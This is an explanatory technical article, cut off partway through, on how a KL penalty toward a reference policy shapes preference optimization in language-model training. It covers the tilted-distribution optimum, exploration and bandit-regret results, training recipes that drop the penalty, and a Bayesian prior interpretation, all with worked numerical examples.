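# What a KL penalty toward a reference policy does during preference optimization

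## The penalised objective and its exact solution

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. It comes after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text and, usually, after developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Developers turn judgements of quality into a numerical reward and adjust the model so that its responses earn a higher reward. The objective they maximise normally also includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In his introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way of keeping such training under control as of 2026.

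Researchers agree on the penalty's one-line formula and on the exact solution to the resulting problem. They disagree about what the penalty is for, and the answer affects which fixed model to use, how strong to make the penalty, and when developers can do without it.

### Policy, reward and reference

In reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the policy is the language model. The model assigns each token in the response a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the response, π(y|x). The reference policy, ρ(y|x), is the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance, usually a frozen copy of the model at the start of training.

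In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers fit to people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers a Reddit post with a pair of summaries, recorded which one they preferred, and trained a network to predict the choice. Their dataset has 64,832 such comparisons. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

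σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is one unit, and 95% of the time when it is three. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Real preferences do not always follow this formula. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, they can be circular, with a first response preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and no assignment of rewards reproduces that. The network also has to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared. Its output is therefore a proxy reward, the score used in training, which can differ from the true reward, the quality the score stands for.

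In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker replaces the reward model and gives a response 1 if it passes, such as by correctly answering a mathematics problem, and 0 if it fails. The dominant algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that GRPO maximises the same penalised objective as RLHF and that some recent work advocates dropping the penalty.

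For a single prompt x, that objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ),

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π. Training averages J over many prompts. The coefficient β, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "prices movement away from the reference distribution", and a larger β holds the policy closer. Its units are units of reward per unit of KL. A value of β therefore means little until one knows the scale of the reward: double every reward and double β, and the best policy stays where it was. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, which gives their settings of β (0.1 for summarising news articles, 0.03 for Reddit posts) a definite meaning.

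The KL penalty predates RLHF on language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recurrent neural networks that composed melodies and, in a second application, generated molecules as strings of characters. Networks trained only to predict the next note produced wandering melodies without theme or structure, so the researchers trained them further with a reward based on rules of music theory. Because such rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, they also wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real music. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network, which they called the prior policy, and penalised KL divergence from it. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying it by c gives the objective above, with c as β.

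The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that Dymetman traces to papers by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Ziegler and colleagues, following Jaques and colleagues, then applied it to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, with rewards learned from human choices. Later work on RLHF inherited this combination of KL control and learned rewards.

### KL divergence and its two directions

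The KL divergence of π from ρ is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training has changed these to 0.5 and 0.5. The log-ratio is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for the first response and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 for the second. The trained policy produces each response half the time, so the KL is the average of the two log-ratios, 0.511 nats.

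Swapping the two policies gives a different value, because the log of ρ/π averaged over the reference's samples is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or 0.368 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people in the field often call it one. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's samples, while the forward KL averages over the reference's samples.

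The two directions differ most at the extremes. If the policy always gives the second response, the reverse KL is log 10, about 2.3 nats, while the forward KL is infinite, because the policy never produces the first response, which has probability 0.9 under the reference. Reverse KL becomes infinite when the policy produces a response that has zero probability under the reference. It penalises moving probability onto a response that is rare under the reference much more than giving up a rare response. A policy that always gives the first response has a reverse KL of only log(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats.

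Ziegler and colleagues tuned β so that their models ended up 10 nats from the reference when writing cheerful continuations of stories, and 6 nats when writing vividly descriptive ones. An average log-ratio of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of a whole continuation. Log-ratios add up along a response, and the continuations were 24 tokens long, so the average shift per token was about 0.42 nats, a factor of 1.5.

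### Deriving the optimum

Each prompt poses its own problem, so x can drop out of the notation. The KL is itself an average over responses drawn from π, which means that both terms of the objective fit inside one average:

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ].

Take a factor of −β outside:

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Since r(y)/β is the log of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator:

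J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y) / ( ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ].

This is nearly a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the quantities ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

τ(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This τ is the tilted distribution: the reference with every probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled. Putting Z τ(y) into the denominator in place of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) gives

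J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ τ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is τ, and the best value of the objective is β log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same derivation as the starting point for a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

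The last equation also holds for policies that fall short of the optimum. A real network may have no setting of its weights that reproduces τ, but among the policies it can represent, the one with the highest J always has the smallest KL(π ‖ τ). Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same task as matching τ in reverse KL, as Dymetman stresses. This divergence from τ equals the policy's shortfall from J(τ) divided by β, and is distinct from the penalty, which measures how far the policy is from ρ.

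Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator of τ and Z by the same factor, so τ is unchanged. This is convenient because comparisons determine only differences in reward, not the constant. If ρ(y) is zero, τ(y) is also zero, so the optimum never includes a response that the reference could not produce, however large its reward.

Dividing τ for one response by τ for another cancels Z and leaves what is probably the most useful form of the result:

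log( τ(y₁) / τ(y₂) ) = log( ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

Under the optimal policy, the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under the reference policy, plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. For a given β, comparing two responses therefore requires only their rewards and reference probabilities.

That matters in practice because nobody can compute Z for a language model. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues could still estimate the optimum in one controlled case, with a smaller model and a known reward from a sentiment classifier, by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the number in their main experiments, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at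 the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. Training pushes the policy toward the exact solution, but a given run may stop well short of it. At larger divergences the check became impractical, because responses typical of the tilted distribution are too rare among the reference's samples.

### A worked example

For example, a prompt might have four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards mean that people would choose D over A 95% of the time and would split evenly between B and C.

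At β = 1 the exponential factors are exp(0) = 1 for A, exp(1) = 2.718 for B and C, and exp(3) = 20.09 for D. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815, 0.245 and 0.201. Their sum is Z = 1.861, and dividing each by Z gives the β = 1 column below. The other columns come from the same procedure.

| | Proxy reward | Reference | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.322 | 0.0004 |
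| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.438 | 0.010 |
| C | 1 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.131 | 0.003 |
| D | 3 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.987 |
| Average proxy reward | | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 2.97 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.011 | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Optimal value, β log Z | | | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.85 |

At β = 4 the optimal policy is hard to distinguish from the reference. At β = 1 the most likely response has changed from A to B, and the probability of D has risen from 1% to about 11%. At β = 0.25 the policy gives D almost every time. As β shrinks further, the probability of D approaches 1 and the KL approaches log 100, about 4.61 nats, which is the maximum for any policy relative to this reference.

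The log-odds identity gives the same numbers pair by pair. Under the reference, the log-odds of D against A are log(0.01/0.60) = −4.09. The reward difference of 3 adds 3/β, so at β = 1 the optimum has log-odds of −1.09, or roughly one D for every three As. The two are equally likely when 3/β = 4.09, which gives a β of about 0.73.

B and C, by contrast, have equal rewards, so the second term of the identity is zero and the odds of B against C are 10 to 3 in every column. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that responses with equal rewards always keep their reference proportions at the optimum, whatever the value of β. In RLVR, all correct answers to a problem normally have the same reward, so an answer that is rare among the correct ones under the reference is just as rare among them at the optimum.

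A policy that has collapsed completely and always gives D has a reward of 3 and a KL of 4.61 nats. At β = 1 its objective is 3 − 4.61 = −1.61, well below the reference policy's 0.42. At β = 0.25 its objective is 1.849, which is 0.003 below the exact optimum of 1.852, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy training run.

The arithmetic is the same whether D is an excellent answer that the reference rarely produces or a bad one that the reward model overrates, because the only reward in the formula is the proxy reward.

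### Three readings of one equation

Researchers gave several reasons for the penalty from the start. Ziegler and colleagues' reasons included keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and, in their story-writing tasks, keeping the text coherent and on topic. Three broader interpretations of the same objective have since developed.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL term "acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore" during training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as a prior, the factor exp(r/β) as evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. The remaining interpretation comes from the theory of bounded rationality. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, describe a decision-maker who weighs the value of an action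 against the resources needed to find it. On this view, the KL term accounts for the information processing used, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat.

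## The penalty as a way to keep the policy exploring

In reinforcement learning, a policy produces its own training data. A response it never samples gets no score, so training cannot reinforce it, even if it is good. Exploration (trying responses whose value is still uncertain) competes with exploitation (repeating what has worked so far). If a policy settles on a few responses too early, learning stalls.

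Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty partly because they expected its entropy bonus to encourage exploration and keep the policy from "collapsing to a single mode." They also wanted to keep summaries close to those the reward model had seen, but that reason concerns errors in the reward and has little to do with exploration.

On a strict version of this reading, the penalty is useful only during training. Once a policy has found the best response to a question, there is no benefit to sampling worse ones at random, and a developer who wants ten different answers can reward variety directly. On this view, any reasonably broad policy could serve as the reference, and developers could drop the penalty as soon as something else kept the samples varied.

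Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse comes from the objective, not from a lack of exploration. Even if training sampled every possible response equally often, the policy with the highest unpenalised reward would still put all its probability on the best response, so more exploration cannot prevent this kind of collapse. The term "entropy bonus" obscures the distinction because it covers both the variety of the samples during training and the variety of the finished policy. The penalty affects both, so evidence that it keeps the finished policy varied does not show that it helped the policy find better responses.

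### Splitting the penalty in two

The log of a ratio is a difference of logs, so the penalty separates into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = H(π) + E[log ρ(y)], where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

H is the entropy, which measures spread. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and log n for one that divides its probability equally among n responses. The second part is the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's samples (its negative is the cross-entropy), and it is highest when the policy always gives the reference's favourite response. The full objective then becomes

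J(π) = E[r(y) + β log ρ(y)] + β H(π).

The penalty contains an entropy bonus with coefficient β, but it also adds β log ρ(y) to the reward of every response. These two parts can conflict, as in the four-response example from the previous section, where the reference gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Policy | Entropy | Average log-probability under the reference | KL from the reference |
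|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Equal probability on all four | 1.39 | −2.18 | 0.80 |
| Always A | 0 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| Always D | 0 | −4.61 | 4.61 |

The policy that spreads its probability evenly has the highest possible entropy, but its penalty is larger than that of the policy that has collapsed onto A. Moving from the reference to the even spread raises entropy by 0.46 nats but lowers the average log-probability under the reference by 1.25 nats.

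The conflict also appears in small changes to the policy. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives A about 32% of the time and D about 11%. Moving a little probability from A to D raises entropy by log(0.322/0.108) = 1.09 per unit moved, because D is rarer, but lowers the average reference log-probability by log(0.60/0.01) = 4.09. The penalty therefore grows by 3 nats per unit moved, which exactly cancels D's reward advantage of 3. The KL penalty pushes away from D here, whereas a plain entropy bonus would push toward it.

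Of two responses, an entropy bonus favours the one with the lower probability under the policy, while the KL penalty favours the one with the lower ratio of policy probability to reference probability. If training has narrowed the policy to a few of the reference's usual responses, both push it to spread out again. If the policy has begun to favour responses the reference rarely produces, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference.

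*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that a plain entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty in which the reference is uniform. The optimal policy under the entropy bonus is proportional to exp(r/β), which contains no reference probabilities. In the example at β = 1, that policy gives D 76% of the time, against 11% under the KL penalty. With only four responses, the entropy bonus clearly leads to more exploration.

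An entropy bonus alone would be a very poor guide for real text, since nearly all of the 10¹¹² or more possible 24-token continuations are gibberish. Suppose one continuation is good and the rest all earn the same lower reward. For the optimal policy under an entropy bonus to produce the good one half the time, its reward advantage must be about 260 times the bonus coefficient. Under the KL penalty, the advantage only has to be 4.6β if the reference assigns the good continuation a probability of 1%. The reference term confines the search to plausible text, but it also makes good responses much harder to find when the reference assigns them low probability.

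The entropy bonus is also difficult to tune. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on its first reasoning models, the AI company Mistral describes training a 3-billion-parameter model with the bonus. The model's entropy still fell when researchers trained it on math alone, but rose out of control when they added code problems and kept the same coefficient.

### The theoretical case: fewer samples

Theorists have made part of the idea that the penalty keeps the policy exploring precise in contextual bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the learner receives a prompt, picks one response, and sees a noisy reward for that response alone. Papers in this area usually write η for 1/β and scale rewards to between 0 and 1.

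They rely on two properties of the tilted distribution τ. The first is that it stays within a fixed ratio of the reference. The optimum multiplies ρ(y) by exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and with rewards between 0 and 1 both exp(r(y)/β) and Z lie between 1 and exp(1/β). Therefore

exp(−1/β) ≤ τ(y)/ρ(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this bound. The bound holds for any reward function in the range, including a badly mistaken estimate. A learner can therefore be greedy, adopting the optimal policy for its current estimate as if the estimate were true, and still sample everything the reference samples.

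Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. An early noisy result leads the learner to estimate the better one's reward at 0. Without a penalty, a greedy learner always picks the other response and never corrects the estimate. With β = 1, it still picks the better response 38% of the time and soon corrects the estimate. With β = 0.1, it picks the better response about once in 150 tries, and with β = 0.02, about once in 70 billion. The chance of trying the better response falls exponentially as the penalty weakens.

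Second, small errors in the estimated reward reduce the policy's performance very little. Zhao and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most the average squared error of the reward estimate, divided by β, where the average is taken under a policy that is optimal for some blend of the estimated and true rewards. Without a penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself. Typical errors shrink as 1/√n with n samples, so squared errors shrink as 1/n.

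A learner then needs on the order of 1/(βε) samples to come within ε of the best value, instead of the usual 1/ε². Leaving out constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward functions, with β = 0.05 this is 2,000 samples instead of 10,000 for ε = 0.01, and 20,000 instead of a million for ε = 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also prove that on the hardest problems, no algorithm can do better than the smaller of the two rates. The penalty therefore saves samples only when ε is smaller than β.

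Their algorithm does not explore deliberately. It samples responses from the reference, fits a reward function to the observed rewards, and computes the tilted distribution for that fit. Then it samples from this new policy, refits the reward function on all the data, and outputs the corresponding tilted distribution. The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is in the class being fitted and that tilted distributions can be computed exactly. It also assumes good coverage, meaning that a reward function that is accurate on the reference's samples must not be wildly wrong elsewhere. Poor coverage lengthens the first stage by an amount that grows as 1/β². When the data are comparisons instead of rewards, the sample sizes gain a further factor that is exponential in the range of the reward.

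*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, drops the coverage assumption. It proves that with the penalty, regret (the total shortfall over T rounds of learning) need grow only as log T, whereas in ordinary bandit problems it can grow as √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The algorithm does explore deliberately, though, by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of any response it is still unsure about, an approach known as optimism.

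Wu and colleagues then showed that greedy sampling achieves logarithmic regret too, without the bonus, which can take a lot of computation. In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, their greedy learner's regret grew at nearly the same rate as an optimistic learner's and ended slightly higher. In theory, leaving out optimism multiplies the regret by an additional factor of at least exp(1/β).

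### How far the theory reaches

That exponential factor limits how far these results apply to language models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) compares the best available guarantees for the greedy and optimistic strategies. Up to shared factors, greedy regret grows as exp(2/β) log T, while optimistic regret grows with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times new data can contradict estimates that fit all the earlier data. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the eluder dimension exceeds exp(2/β) log T. Over 5,000 rounds, that threshold is about 63 when β = 1 and about 190,000 when β = 0.2.

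Wang and colleagues also ran both strategies for 5,000 rounds on a toy problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, varying β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened, the greedy learner could remain stuck on inferior responses, and the optimistic learner overtook it. They attribute the greedy learner's early success to the randomness it gets from the reference, so a nearly deterministic reference would provide much less exploration.

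In practice, RLHF uses penalties far inside the weak range. If the rewards of possible news summaries span four standard deviations, Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.025 when rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the theory. The bound on the ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's is then exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which rules out almost nothing.

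A deeper difficulty is that the regret counts shortfalls on the penalised objective, so an algorithm with logarithmic regret may do poorly on reward alone. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give this caution in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, which nearly settles the simplest case, with K responses and no prompts. When β is above √(K/T), where T is the number of rounds, regret grows as K/β times a factor between log T and (log T)². Below that threshold, it grows as √(KT), much as it would with no penalty. For 100 responses and a million rounds, the threshold is β = 0.01.

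In the four-response example with β = 4, the best achievable value of the objective is 0.46, and the untrained reference scores 0.42. A policy that never moved from the reference would lose only 0.04 per round, even though its average reward would stay at 0.42 out of a possible 3. A strong penalty therefore makes learning fast partly because the best policy scores only slightly higher on the objective than the reference does. Ji and colleagues note that earlier analyses of KL-regularised methods, which measured reward without the penalty, still gave sample requirements on the order of 1/ε².

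The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues offers some circumstantial evidence from practice. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter Claude and DeepSeek's R1 improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning has usually needed in other fields. But these models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that pretraining from the effect of the penalty.

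### When the reference holds the policy back

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a small task where success requires something the reference policy seldom does. They trained an 85-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

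Success on the longer sums depended on a few tokens. Given 1381 + 1328, a model trained on three-digit numbers was prone to copying out the numbers as though they were shorter, and whenever it did, its final answer was wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens where this mistake can occur critical tokens. The pretrained model's certainty was noticeably lower on these tokens than elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.33 for the model trained on three digits and 0.13 for the one trained on seven.

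A modified penalty weights the log-ratio at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, raised to a chosen power. The penalty applies in full where the pretrained model is sure of the next token and almost disappears where its probabilities are nearly uniform. With a model pretrained on seven digits and then trained on eight, the modified penalty clearly outperformed the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to where it had started.

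This is the expected behaviour when the reference term outweighs the entropy term. Suppose the reference gives the right choice a 2% chance at one critical token, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The right choice becomes the more likely one at the optimum only when β is below 0.26. If the answer needs three such choices, the reference probability of getting all three right is 0.000008, and β has to be below 0.085. The reward stays at 1 while the penalty adds up over the critical tokens, so the penalty can be especially large for long chains of reasoning.

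Besides being small, the experiment by Vassoyan and colleagues compared two forms of the penalty with each other, so despite the paper's title, its main result does not show that training without a penalty would have worked better. They also acknowledge that weighting by certainty does not help where the reference is confidently wrong. The starting model may also matter, since models pretrained on more digits began with better scores on longer sums but tended to level off during reinforcement learning. One explanation they offer is that a model with fewer early mistakes has less incentive to explore.

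### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

In RLVR, where an automatic check provides the reward, several recipes omit the KL penalty. The best known is DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO presented in *DAPO* (2025). Its objective has no reference model, and the remaining restraint is a clip that limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. The clip allows larger increases in a token's probability than decreases, a technique called Clip-Higher, which makes it easier for rare tokens to become common. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes removing the KL term as a further way to encourage exploration, but warns that the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

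*Magistral*, a paper from Mistral, dropped the penalty because the policy moved far from the reference under GRPO with or without it, and keeping a second model in memory to compute it was not worthwhile. The researchers also expected good reasoning to look very different from the original model's output, and found that the penalty "primarily hinders training". They tried replacing the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's weights, but found it simpler to keep entropy steady by adjusting the upper clip limit between 0.26 and 0.28.

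Magistral Medium, trained without the KL penalty, went from solving 27% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination to 74%. A large model can therefore improve greatly without the penalty, but Mistral published no matching run with it, so it is unclear how much leaving the penalty out contributed.

Dropping the KL penalty removes the pull back toward the reference policy after a rare response succeeds, but it doesn't make the policy try anything new. DAPO compares several responses to the same problem and discards any problem where all are right or all are wrong, because those groups provide no training signal. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a correct one less than 2% of the time, with or without a penalty.

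Research papers in 2026 still use DAPO's objective, which has no KL penalty. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses it for all three of its reinforcement learning stages, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses it as the baseline, with a reward based only on correctness. These papers show that training without the penalty has become an ordinary choice in RLVR research, but they do not show what the largest developers do.

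The most direct comparison partly supports both sides. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on dialogue, scored by a learned reward model, and on programming problems, scored by automatic tests. With the standard penalty, KL divergence stopped rising early in training and reward levelled off. Without the penalty, reward rose and then dropped suddenly as the policy collapsed into degenerate output.

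Their own alternative avoided both outcomes. It has the reference model correct the policy's response with as few changes as possible, then trains the policy toward the corrected version whenever that version gets more reward. The reference model leaves a good response nearly unchanged, however unlikely it was to produce that response itself. Reward kept rising under this method, even as the policy moved steadily further from the reference.

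We would expect the early plateau if the reference term was limiting exploration, although a smaller β might have raised it. The collapse shows that removing the penalty without an adequate replacement can be dangerous. In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues added their refiner to DAPO and improved its average score on four programming benchmarks by a relative 31%. But the refiner also supplies corrected answers to learn from, so the gain does not come only from freer exploration.

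## The penalty as a Bayesian prior

On the Bayesian reading, the reference policy is the prior, the probability of each response before anyone has judged it. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the evidence from the reward to give the posterior, which is the policy that training should aim for. Because the penalty is part of what defines that policy, developers cannot drop it once training has found good responses, as they could if it only helped the policy explore.

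This view comes from control theory, where researchers wanted to use statistical inference to plan the movements of robots and other systems.

### Conditioning on success

Applying Bayes' rule requires an observation, but a reward is only a number. Control theorists therefore invent an event to treat as observed. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) add a variable that equals 1 when a task succeeds, and set the probability of success to exp(−cost). They then work out which actions are probable given success. They call this observation "assumed" because nobody has seen the task succeed.

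Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the same device in a tutorial that became a standard reference. For a single response to a prompt, let O = 1 mean "this response was optimal", with probability

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With the reference as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

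P(y | O = 1) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / P(O = 1),

which is the tilted distribution, with P(O = 1) as the constant Z.

In the four-response example, the rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 3 become −3, −2, −2 and 0. At β = 1, the probabilities of being optimal are 0.050 for A, 0.135 each for B and C, and 1 for D. If we draw responses from the reference and keep each one with its probability of being optimal, we keep about 9.3% of them, and these follow the tilted distribution exactly. At β = 0.25 we keep only 1%, and nearly all of them are D.

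*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) reaches the same formula by treating KL divergence from a system's uncontrolled behaviour as a control cost. In one example, a tower of four blocks has to move to the opposite side of a ring with four locations, one block and one step at a time. The solution gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, because both routes are equally good. The posterior keeps every good solution in proportion to its prior probability, whereas a planner that looks for a single best sequence has to pick one.

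### The objective as a lower bound

Exact posteriors are usually impossible to compute. A common substitute is variational inference, which picks, from a family of manageable distributions, the one closest to the posterior in reverse KL. It does so by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Here the evidence is O = 1, and the manageable distributions are the policies a network can represent:

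log P(O = 1) = log Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

= log E[ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

≥ E[ r(y)/β − log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) ] = J(π)/β.

The second line multiplies and divides each term by π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's samples. The third line uses Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The result is the penalised objective divided by β. Statisticians call such a bound the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), gives this derivation for language models with β = 1.

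The gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ τ). In the example at β = 1, it is 0.20 nats for the untrained reference and 2.23 nats for a policy that always answers D, so the collapsed policy is a much worse approximation to the posterior.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers face two separate problems. The first is modelling, which means deciding what distribution over responses they want. Exponentiating a reward is one way to define it. If a chatbot must never curse, the target could instead be the reference with every cursing response removed and the rest kept in proportion. The second problem is inference, which means getting samples from the chosen target. Developers can use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, or they can leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable responses as it produces them.

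The division helps diagnose failures. Ziegler and colleagues' policies earned less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL because of a failure of inference, which longer training mostly fixed. When a reward model overrates a bad answer, the target is wrong, and better training only brings the policy closer to that target.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, citing what they call a double dissociation. Models degenerate under reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation, but divergence minimisation works well even without reinforcement learning. For example, Generative Distributional Control (GDC) minimises forward KL from a target distribution and gets comparable results. They therefore argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximises reward.

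The first premise has weakened since 2022. Korbak and colleagues could point to repetitive or disfluent output in translation, summarisation, story generation and several other tasks. But Mistral's Magistral improved greatly without any KL penalty, so omitting the divergence term does not always ruin a model. Magistral's training used automatic checkers and clipped updates, which may explain the difference, but if so, whether a model degrades depends on more than divergence.

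The second premise is true but supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. GDC doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it still needs a preference signal, because its target is the pretrained model adjusted to satisfy some constraint or score. The comparison therefore changes the training algorithm but not the information about what people want. Without that information, minimising divergence from the reference would return the reference.

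The two frameworks also differ less than they must for the argument to hold. Plain reward maximisation matches a distribution too, the one that the tilted distribution approaches as β goes to 0. The degenerate case differs from the healthy one in how broad the target is. The argument therefore supports thinking carefully about the target, but it does not establish that a good target must be built from the pretrained model.

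Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β, and that they could not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL in experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022. That relationship does follow from the tilted distribution in a simple case. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 KL). This result describes the optimal policy at each β, but a policy partway through training need not be optimal for any β.

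### Pass/fail rewards and the filtered model

With a pass/fail reward the Bayesian reading becomes almost literal, because there is a real event to condition on: the response passed. Conditioning the reference on it gives what Dymetman calls the filtered model,

p*(y) = ρ(y)/A if y passes, and 0 if it fails,

where A is the reference's pass rate. Drawing from the reference until a response passes produces samples from exactly this distribution.

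Reward alone cannot distinguish the filtered model from other policies that give only passing responses, because they all earn 1, whether they produce one distinct correct answer or a thousand. Among these policies, the filtered model has the smallest KL from the reference, −log A, so even a tiny penalty favours it over the others.

The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each passing response by exp(1/β), leaves the failing ones alone, and rescales. Its pass rate is therefore

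μ = A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β)).

As β goes to 0, exp(1/β) grows without limit and μ approaches 1, while the passing responses keep their reference proportions. The limit is the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates the setting with five responses, of which three pass:

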